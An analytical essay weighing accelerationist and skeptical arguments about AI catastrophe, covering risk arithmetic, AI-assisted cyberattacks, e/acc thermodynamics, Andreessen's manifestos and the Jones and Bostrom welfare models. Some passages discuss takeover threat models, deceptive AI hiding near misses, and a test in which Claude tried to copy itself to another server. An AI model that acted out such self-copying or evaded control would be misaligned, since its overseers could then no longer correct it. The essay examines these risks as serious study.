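Imagine a hundred independent projects, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any round. On average one of them fails in the first round, and the others learn from it. Now imagine a single system that everyone shares, with a 1 percent chance in each round of ending everything. The average loss in the first round is the same, one hundredth of the total. But the probability that the shared system survives *n* rounds is

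P(survival) = 0.99ⁿ

which is about 0.61 for 50 rounds and falls below one half at the 69th. If nobody learned anything or replaced the projects that failed, about 61 of the hundred would also be left after 50 rounds. The chance of losing all of them, however, would be less than one in 10⁴⁰.

Learning makes the difference larger. If lessons from early failures halve the risk each round, only about two of the hundred projects fail in total. Nobody would survive the shared system's first failure to learn from it, but people can learn from near misses. If they learn enough to halve the risk each round, the system's chance of lasting indefinitely is about 0.98. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI is a shared system and still be optimistic, provided that small failures give warning of large ones. Deceptive AI systems would weaken this optimism by hiding some of the near misses.

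AI development has features of both cases. Many companies compete, and a bad product usually harms only its own customers. But many products run on a few underlying models, so a flaw in one model can appear in every product built on it. Regulation can create a shared system too. Thierer objects to a global AI authority partly because its mistakes would bind everyone, leaving no country to demonstrate a better approach. Most regulatory mistakes are easier to reverse than extinction, though a world dictatorship might not be.

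The same arithmetic applies to failed predictions of doom. In *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023), Thierer recalls that in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted the end of human life by the end of the century unless a single government controlled all major weapons. Russell was wrong, but if the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war had been 1 percent, humanity would still have had about a 61 percent chance of reaching 2000. Survival is evidence against Russell's near-certainty, but much weaker evidence that the danger was small.

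### AI-assisted cyberattacks as a test

Skeptics reply that AI systems' errors so far have been local and correctable. A chatbot gives bad advice, someone complains, and the company changes the chatbot. Some recent errors were more alarming but still support the reply. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means such as exposed credentials, which their owners can revoke.

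Cyberattacks are a harder case for the reply, because attackers want to cause harm and can easily repeat a successful method. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models (models that anyone can download) or illegally resold access to other models. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, but they exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect. The agency said that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

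This is good evidence for the skeptics, because attackers gained a powerful new tool and the defenses that people had built through decades of mistakes still worked against it. Defenders have gained as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

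The finding has limits even for current attacks. The NCSC said that good practice *could* prevent them, but many organizations do not follow it. Horne expected trouble because attackers could now exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for years. The NCSC could also describe only the attacks it knew about, and it warned that future tools might be built for stealth.

Attacks with cheap models also can't show what stronger ones could do. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with many recommended defenses. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. An older model,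 GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The models had some advantages that real attackers might lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC does not think the result proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but thinks the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks. The agency expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

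Neither result bears directly on misalignment, since people chose the targets in both cases. Security practices that keep criminals out might not stop an AI system from pursuing its own aims inside the company that built it. The results are more informative about whether people can correct problems faster than harm occurs. The NCSC now advises organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

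## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics and evolution

Effective accelerationists defend trial and error with physics and evolutionary biology, rather than with the record of earlier technologies, as Wildavsky did. They argue that nature favors competing, growing and ever more intelligent civilizations, and that a government trying to direct AI is bound to fail. If they are right, whether AI's errors are survivable matters much less in practice, because no central authority could prevent them.

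### Origins and standing

The name "effective accelerationism" appeared on Twitter on May 31 and June 1, 2022, when several users took credit for inventing a new philosophy, according to Know Your Meme. It is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who worry about AI. Effective accelerationism's best-known founders used the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. In late 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former Google quantum computing engineer. Verdon now runs Extropic, which develops energy-efficient chips for AI, so he stands to gain from the growth he recommends.

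Verdon's posts may overstate his views. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview published in July 2026, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that Twitter's algorithm rewarded extreme opinions, so he invented a character who took the position farthest from the prevailing worry about AI. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Bayeslord has insisted the movement does not oppose work on alignment, which Bayeslord calls "reliability engineering".

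Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, adopted the label. The New Atlantis mentions an informal poll in which followers split about evenly between left and right, and Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes Tan calling himself a moderate Democrat. But during the 2024 presidential campaign, figures aligned with the movement strongly supported Donald Trump.

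Its standing since then is disputed. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the movement mostly dead because AI is now so ordinary that enthusiasm about it no longer sets anyone apart. One reader replied that the movement may have faded because it got the unregulated industry it wanted. Verdon similarly told Hsu that "we won", at least for now. He also said that he used to want no centralization at all but now thinks a balance is important. He would eventually accept some AI regulation but thinks it is best to have none for now.

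### What the movement took from Nick Land

The older accelerationism comes from Nick Land, an English philosopher who led a circle of students and artists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) contrasts capitalism with a thermostat, which uses feedback to keep a room at the same temperature. Under capitalism, he argues, commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway process with no purpose except its own growth. He calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master".

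Verdon and Bayeslord credit Land with emphasizing that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they are far more optimistic about where it leads. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker article, recalls a 1994 talk in which Land said that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land agreed with the philosopher Vincent Lê that whether one is *for* this process is beside the point, whereas effective accelerationists are emphatically for it. Lê's essay *The no-human future* (2026) contrasts Land's philosophy of human extinction with Andreessen's assurance that the "techno-capital machine" works for people.

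Land expects something very like AI catastrophe and does not mourn it, so he is not a skeptic. Effective accelerationism shares his picture of capitalism as an intelligence with its own direction, so it needs some further reason to think that direction will suit human beings. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) says that nobody has really refuted the case for human replacement. Verdon hopes that people and machines will live in symbiosis, but also says he has no special loyalty to biological life.

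### The argument in seven steps

Verdon and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022 as a list of short points. Free energy, the quantity on which the argument depends, is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. At a constant temperature it equals energy minus temperature times entropy, where entropy is roughly a measure of disorder. Put in order, the argument runs:

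1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England called this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is matter of this kind. Reproduction creates more captors of free energy, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence is a faster form of adaptation, because it lets an organism find patterns that lead to resources.
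4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilization, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
5. A population adapts at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness, so a civilization must keep experimenting in every direction.
6. Central control suppresses variance. It also relies on simple models of a system too complex to model, and it fails if someone corrupts the people at the top.
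7. People should therefore let the system adapt by itself and help it to accelerate, following the "will of the universe".

Thompson, a cultural theorist, thought individualists need a bountiful nature that rewards skill. Verdon describes an extremely bountiful one, with most of its free energy still untapped beyond the solar system. This may help explain his argument's appeal, but each step still needs to be checked separately.

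### What England's physics shows

England started from a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature *T*, one form of it is

P(path) / P(reverse path) = exp(*Q* / *kT*)

where *Q* is the heat that the system releases along the path and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The reverse path is the same sequence of states run backward, with any outside driving run backward as well. If a change releases heat equal to 10*kT*, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal. Changes that release a lot of heat are very hard to undo.

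From this England derived the minimum heat that a self-copying system must release, given how fast it grows and how easily it breaks down. He also argued that matter driven by a strong outside source of energy, such as molecules in bright light, can drift into arrangements that it reaches by absorbing and releasing a lot of energy, because those changes are hard to reverse. Such matter may come to look adapted to its surroundings without natural selection. This work is serious physics and offers a suggestive idea about how life began.

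It does not show that the universe "exponentially favors" whatever captures the most free energy. The exponential compares a path with its own reverse, but the claim in *Notes* requires comparing different futures. Which of two futures is more likely also depends on how stable each one is and what barriers lie on the way. The heat released in reaching a state also doesn't determine how much the system will release once it is there. In a 2021 experiment that England worked on, small flapping robots confined in a ring spent most of their time in the orderly patterns that their motion disturbed least. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't supply the missing comparison, because it requires only that the entropy of an isolated system not fall, and sets no speed at which it must rise.

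The step from molecules to markets is weaker still. The Soviet economy used more energy per unit of output than Western economies did, so a preference for dissipation would hardly count against central planning. The same preference would favor a forest fire, which releases in hours the energy that trees took decades to store. *Notes* avoids such examples by changing the quantity partway through, from free energy that becomes entropy to free energy that becomes "utility", which physics does not define. Verdon now emphasizes persistence as well, but persistence does not require high energy use, since a bacterial spore can survive for centuries using almost no energy.

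A reader of *The slow death of the accelerationist* made the related objection that if everything people do is part of nature, then so are altruists and regulators, and that the movement has never explained in thermodynamic terms why they arise. The laws of physics allow both a regulated AI industry and an unregulated one.

### Fisher's theorem, variance and welfare

The claim about variance rests on a theorem that the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. He stated that the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time. Biologists now usually read this more narrowly. It covers only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes by changing how common each gene is, and holds everything else fixed, including the environment. The variance in question is the *additive* genetic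 variance, which comes from the average effects of individual genes. For types that breed true, with constant fitness and separate generations, the theorem becomes

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

If a population is split equally between two types, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with fitness 1.2, its mean fitness is 1.10. Each type lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01. Selection raises the mean by the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.01 / 1.10, or about 0.009. After one generation, the fitter type makes up about 54.5 percent of the population and mean fitness is about 1.109.

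Fitness here means how many descendants a type leaves. It says nothing about how well they live. Suppose the slower type has a welfare of 10 on some scale and the faster type, which spends everything on breeding, has a welfare of 2:

| Generation | Share of faster type | Variance in fitness | Mean fitness | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.0100 | 1.100 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 0.0099 | 1.109 | 5.64 |
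| 10 | 86.1% | 0.0048 | 1.172 | 3.11 |
| 26 | 99.1% | 0.0003 | 1.198 | 2.07 |

Fitness can rise every generation while welfare falls. In a simple case of the Price equation, selection changes mean welfare by the covariance of fitness and welfare divided by mean fitness. Selection therefore makes a population better off only if the types that multiply faster also tend to live better. Chickens are the most numerous birds on earth because people breed them for food, but few observers would say they live well.

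*Notes* says that nobody need worry about intelligent AI systems that feel nothing, because conscious systems will outcompete them, but it gives no evidence. A stronger defense is that market competition is more like selective breeding by customers than natural selection, because firms survive by selling people what they want. That is often true, and it explains much of the prosperity that accelerationists admire. But it depends on people having money to spend and being able to judge what they buy. Verdon complains that the pursuit of pleasure leads to slot machines and TikTok "brain rot", yet companies competing for customers built both. Competition would be even less reliable at giving people what they want if AI systems did most of the buying.

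The table also complicates the advice to maximize variance. Competition uses up variance as the fitter type takes over, so new variation has to come from somewhere else. A ruler who banned the slower type at the start would eliminate all the variance and raise mean fitness to 1.2 at once. But the ruler would have to know beforehand which type was fitter, and Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge is a good reason to doubt that he could. The case for experimentation therefore rests more on our ignorance of which type is fitter than on Fisher's theorem.

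Hsu suggested to Verdon that worried technologists would accept as much variance as possible if they could prevent the outcomes that are disastrous for humans. Verdon replied that nobody can remove only the disasters, because breakthroughs also come from the extremes of the distribution. But it is sometimes possible to limit bad extremes without losing good ones, as when staged vaccine trials limit the harm from a bad vaccine without ruling out a very good one. Verdon would be right if the most valuable AI research were also the most dangerous. That may be partly true, but it does not follow from any theorem. Fisher's theorem also assumes that the population survives to the next generation.

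### Why complexity does not make all control fail

Complex systems are often impossible to predict in detail, and *Notes* is right that a government with total surveillance would still misunderstand a society. But control does not always require prediction. The thermostat in Land's example keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of tomorrow's weather, and speed limits reduce deaths even though traffic is unpredictable. Like Hayek's argument, the objection from unpredictability is therefore stronger against planning every use of AI than against testing particular models.

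Verdon now seems to accept a version of this distinction. He told Hsu that because little information can reach the top of a hierarchy, the top should exert little control. His example was the Federal Reserve, which makes one choice for the whole economy and leaves the rest to companies. His older point about corruption is still strong. Whoever captures the central authority in a hierarchy controls all of it, and an authority over AI would attract people who want power.

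### From what nature favors to what people should do

Even if thermodynamics favored expanding machine civilizations, it would not follow that anyone ought to help. A reader of *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because, he says, the universe wills that she die and her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but he has given no reason to withhold treatment.

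Verdon sometimes argues instead that progress is inevitable, and he told Hsu that people have no power to stop it. Yet he also warned against killing AI "in the womb" and said that the world is much more steerable than most people think. The movement has something to campaign for only if people can steer progress, in which case its direction is partly a matter of choice.

A better defense of the slogan "accelerate or die" starts from an aim that most people already have, that their children, their ideas or their civilization should continue. Conditions change, and whatever cannot adapt eventually dies out. Verdon gives the example of an asteroid heading for two versions of Earth, one that kept advancing and can deflect it and one that stopped and cannot. On this reading, the slogan means only that people who want something to last should want it to become more capable. That claim is reasonable,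 and it does not depend on deriving a duty from physics.

But an argument from survival also gives people a reason to avoid whatever might kill them, including AI. A person who wants civilization to last a million years should be willing to give up some speed for a lower chance of extinction, and deciding how much requires an estimate of the danger. It also matters who survives. A parent who wants her children to live gains nothing if they die and machines survive, and Verdon's impartial concern for all "lifelike" matter is a further moral claim that she need not share.

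Verdon defends that impartiality by arguing that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, so people should pursue persistence directly. Evolution may well have produced pain as a warning, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a warning. A dying patient's pain can no longer help her survive, yet she has as much reason as anyone to want it to stop.

### Whether competing AIs would keep one another in check

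The movement's most important claim about safety does not depend on this physics. Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in capability, because the owner of an AI system far ahead of the others could predict and dominate everyone else. He therefore wants capabilities to spread widely, through open-source models and computers that individuals own. He has called for a "Second Amendment" for AI computing power, an idea that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) took for its title. He expects that countries would fight terrible wars if each had a single supreme AI, but that no AI could win if there were many of similar strength.

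This is an objection to the step in the argument for AI catastrophe from a capable, misaligned agent to the loss of human control. Such an agent may be smarter than the people trying to correct it, but it would also face other AIs as smart as itself. The objection is serious for any scenario in which one system defeats an otherwise defenseless world.

However, a balance of power among AIs may protect them from one another without protecting people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which was too weak to be one of the parties and no longer existed as a state by 1795. Humans could be in the same position if AIs controlled most of the economy and the weapons. Competition might bring this about, since by Verdon's own reasoning a company or an army that hands more decisions to faster machines will beat one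 that waits for human approval.

Verdon answers that people would be parties to the balance. He wants everyone to own a personal AI as an extension of themselves, so that the strong would have to bargain with billions of well-equipped individuals. Law might also help. Rich and powerful people mostly respect the property of weaker ones because the same rules protect their own, and AIs that trade with each other might avoid expropriating anyone for a similar reason. Both possibilities are worth taking seriously, but a personal AI protects its owner only if it is loyal, which people worried about misalignment doubt. Decentralization is therefore a much better defense against a tyrant who controls an AI than against an AI that nobody controls.

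How far it helps against misalignment depends on whether the systems fail together, and on how much harm one of them can do alone. Suppose there are 100 equally capable AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of being misaligned:

- If the failures are independent and a takeover needs a majority, the danger is negligible. The chance that more than half are misaligned is less than one in 10²⁴.
- If all 100 share the same flaw, because they are copies of one model or had similar training, the chance that every one of them is misaligned is 10 percent, and having many of them adds no protection.
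- If a single misaligned AI can do irreparable harm, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, independence makes things worse. The chance that at least one of the 100 is misaligned is above 99.99 percent.

Verdon responds to the danger from a single AI by arguing that better AI can strengthen the systems under attack, whether computer networks or human bodies. He also points out that current models keep little memory between tasks and show little tendency to preserve themselves, though he accepts that this could change. Strengthening the systems under attack would work if defenders could keep pace with attackers, but the argument from evolution does not show that they will. Immune systems, for example, do not always beat new diseases.

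### Buterin's selective acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as rapid vaccine development, air filtering against airborne disease, and software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws. He calls this program d/acc, where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralized" and "democratic". He notes that Switzerland's mountains have made it easy to defend and that it has stayed unusually free, and he wants technology to give everyone a similar defensive advantage.

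Buterin and Verdon debated their programs on a podcast in 2026. Both dislike concentrated power and are interested in open source, but a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes their difference as whether to push progress as fast as possible or to accelerate more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon would mostly let markets find the direction of technology, while Buterin thinks people can and should influence it.

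He has some reason to think so, because markets undersupply most protection against pandemics. A filter in a classroom, for example, also protects the pupils' families, who do not pay for it, so companies will sell fewer filters than would be worth having. Subsidies and prizes can make up the difference without requiring an authority to approve each new invention, so d/acc is compatible with much of what *Notes* says about central planning.

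Accelerationists can object that someone still has to decide what counts as defensive. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who patch them and the criminals who exploit them. Verdon also thinks that people who dwell on a disaster make it more likely, and gives the example of researchers who study dangerous viruses and then let one escape. This is far-fetched as a general law about beliefs, but laboratory accidents are a real risk of defensive research.

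The program's filters and secure software would block some of the ways an AI, whether misaligned or misused, might attack people, but they would do little about an AI that persuades its users to trust it or one that already runs the institutions they depend on.

Hsu told Verdon that he could not recall meeting a strongly free-market libertarian who feared AI catastrophe. Buterin may be a partial counterexample. He may not be a strict libertarian, but he built a financial system designed to work without banks or governments, and he still takes loss of control seriously enough to want AI development to go more carefully.

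## Venture capital manifestos and the cost of delay

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), the most widely read defense of accelerating AI, argues that AI will improve almost everything people care about and will not kill them. The argument relies little on physics. Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers, published the essay in June 2023 through a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

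Four months later, Andreessen restated the case as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where many lines begin "We believe". The founders of effective accelerationism come first in its list of "patron saints". Much of the manifesto fits Wildavsky's account of individualists. Andreessen praises competition and "leaps into the unknown", and he thinks technology can solve any material problem. He admits that natural resource use has sharp limits but thinks technology has none.

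He and his firm have kept to this position. In Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, he still said that AI is best understood as code. The firm has also reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (a16z, 2023), whose summary calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. In May 2026 he told Joe Rogan that he expected AI's long-term impact to be "overwhelmingly positive" (Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*).

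According to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he also thinks utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because a world of eight billion people is messy. He may well be right about hospitals and law firms, but slow public adoption does not limit how fast an AI company can use its own systems for research. A system that had escaped control could also act without waiting for customers to adopt it.

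### Whether AI can have goals

In the June essay, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", the mistake of attributing to a thing a property that nothing of its kind can have. He argues that animals have motives because evolution made them compete to survive, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. Because AI is not alive, he says, it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can. If he is right, the argument for AI catastrophe fails at its first premise, that AI systems will be agents that pursue goals.

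But "want" has two meanings. A person who wants something usually feels a desire for it, and Andreessen may be right that no AI system does. We also say that a system wants an outcome when it chooses actions that bring the outcome about and changes them if something gets in the way. A guided missile, for example, turns to follow its target without feeling anything about it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the World Economic Forum that even a thermostat is an agent, because it measures the temperature and responds to it. The argument for catastrophe requires only this second kind of wanting, combined with far greater ability.

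AI could also do great harm without wanting anything. The Chernobyl reactor had no aims, and its designers did not want it to explode. Andreessen predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he says that how it is allowed to operate may matter more than anything ever has. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster. If people give AI that much control, its errors could be disastrous even if it has no aims of its own.

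Some scientists make a more careful version of his point. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* asks why even a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and suggests that people expect it to because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligent machines will be power-hungry by nature, but the argument for catastrophe treats power only as a means to other goals. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

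Hinton's reasoning is better than the example he used to illustrate it, a test in which Anthropic's AI model Claude tried to copy itself to another server. The testers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs and had spelled out how it might make the copy. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do without such strong encouragement.

According to an article in Communications of the ACM, language models cannot plan, because an agent carrying out a plan must know when it has completed each step, and these models cannot tell what is true. Newer systems have made this objection outdated. An AI agent that writes software runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network, which it could hardly have done without finding out which of its steps had worked.

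In the sense that matters for safety, having a goal means persisting through obstacles. But people give these systems their tasks, and succeeding at a task does not show that a system has lasting aims of its own or would resist being shut down.

Andreessen calls the fear of AI catastrophe unscientific and asks what its testable hypothesis is. The challenge is fair, and no experiment can safely test the final step to extinction, but researchers can test earlier steps, such as whether agents get around restrictions or interfere with attempts to correct them. His own claim that "AI has no goals" faces the same challenge. If it is a prediction about behavior, the evidence increasingly counts against it. If he means that, by definition, only living things can have goals, no observation could count against it, but then we can't use it to predict what AI systems will do.

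### What past panics can prove

Andreessen's second argument is that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new inventions, many of which now look silly. He acknowledges that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, so a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about.

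If every important technology causes a panic, as he assumes, then dangerous technologies cause panics as reliably as harmless ones. The panic about AI is therefore not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe.

The record might still show how often new technologies turn out badly. Suppose a hundred important technologies have arrived and none has ended humanity. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating a probability from a record and nothing else. After *n* cases without a disaster, it puts the chance of one in the next case at

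1 / (*n* + 2)

or 1 in 102 here. A risk of about 1 percent would justify rejecting confident predictions of doom, but it is far too high to ignore. The formula also treats AI as one more technology like the others, which is what worried technologists deny. A reply collected in *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"* complains that he shows AI to be safe by grouping it with safe technologies. A pessimist could group it instead with the arrival of more capable species, and extinct flightless birds would supply a very different record.

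The record is also incomplete in ways that favor optimism. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the June essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. In the 1920s, for example, doctors warned that lead in gasoline would slowly poison the public. Because they were right, people don't remember their warnings as a panic.

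Other warnings look mistaken because people acted on them. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments began phasing out the gases after a 1987 treaty, and the layer is slowly recovering. Someone who knew only that the catastrophe never came might think the warning was as unfounded as the scares about electric light.

Extinction is the extreme case of survivorship bias. Bankrupt companies leave records, so researchers can correct for studying only the survivors. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that humanity survived, whether the dangers it faced were large or small.

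The record does show that newspapers and the public are easily alarmed, and that novelty alone is a poor reason for fear. That is a reason to discount fears of AI that come from films, but much less of a reason to discount an argument with stated premises or warnings from people who build the technology. Andreessen admits that some of those who warn about AI are real innovators, and he explains their warnings as a way of boasting about their work. He also compares the worry to an apocalyptic cult. The premises could still be correct even if either explanation is true of some people. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thinks Andreessen never answers the question.

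Nuclear power is a better precedent for Andreessen. In the manifesto he blames the precautionary principle for holding it back, and his 2025 conversation with Ellis compares fears of nuclear technology with fears of AI. Many countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. Fear of a technology can therefore lead to deaths, but this doesn't show that the fear of AI is mistaken.

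### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In the manifesto, Andreessen applies this lesson to AI. He writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that preventing a life-saving AI is a form of murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped at the deaths AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics, and left out his list of enemies, which includes "existential risk". But faster development could also cause deaths if it makes catastrophe more likely, and Andreessen doesn't estimate how many people would die from either delay or speed.

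The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares them in a simple model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year also brings a probability *δ* that everyone dies:

consumption = *c*₀ × exp(*gT*)

probability of survival = exp(−*δT*)

To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. Expected welfare is the probability of survival times the utility that each person gets from consumption, added up over the population and all future years. Being dead has a utility of zero. Society does best by running the AI as long as

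*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI and the right side is the extra growth.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. He sets *g* at 10 percent, a deliberately generous assumption that is five times the long-run American growth rate. For *δ* he tries 1 and 2 percent a year, and says he made these figures up. At 1 percent, the expected loss from the first year of AI is 6 × 1 = 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so AI is worth running. At 2 percent the loss is 12 percent, and society should not start. The break-even value of *δ* is 10 / 6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

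How long to continue depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number *γ*, the curvature of utility. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. As people get richer, further goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop the AI when *v* reaches 10. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Jones gets these results:

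| Curvature (*γ*) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The first row looks reckless, but even there the gamble is only moderately attractive. On Jones's scale, utility rises from 6 today to 10 if all goes well, but a one-third chance of extinction lowers the average to about 6.7. With a curvature (*γ*) of 2 or more, utility has a ceiling. At 2, infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-time extinction risk above one in seven. At 3, the limit is about 8 percent.

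Poorer people should accept more risk, because they have more to gain from growth. If *γ* is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should be willing to start the AI at a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than about 0.8 percent.

### Longer lives and Bostrom's surgery

Jones notes an important exception to this caution. If AI leads to cures that extend life, its benefits and risks are both measured in years of life, and extra years do not lose value as quickly as extra goods do, so large risks can be worth taking. This is the strongest form of Andreessen's claim, since he is talking about deaths rather than cheaper goods.

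Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI catastrophe, has worked out this case in detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing advanced AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

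He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching increases expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This limit depends on treating a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. Discounting future years at 3 percent, a common rate in economics, lowers it to about 44 percent even with the 1,400 years. These are still very high risks, and many technologists who want AI stopped would estimate a lower one.

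Society can also launch later, just as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. During the wait, some people die who might have been saved. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. In a simplified version of his model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percent of the probability of success.

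He finds that the best delay is usually only a few years. It is short when safety research is fast, because the danger soon passes, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. He favors moving quickly until developers can build such a system, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, finds accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. People who care only about those now alive can therefore oppose rapid AI development if they think the risk is high and a few more years of research would greatly reduce it.

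### Whether future generations count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. According to the preface to the forum version, he had also planned to analyze the choice from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival, but left this for future work that may never be done. Excluding future people makes a great difference. If a cure comes ten years late, people who die in the meantime lose everything, but people born later lose almost nothing. Extinction would prevent those later people from ever living.

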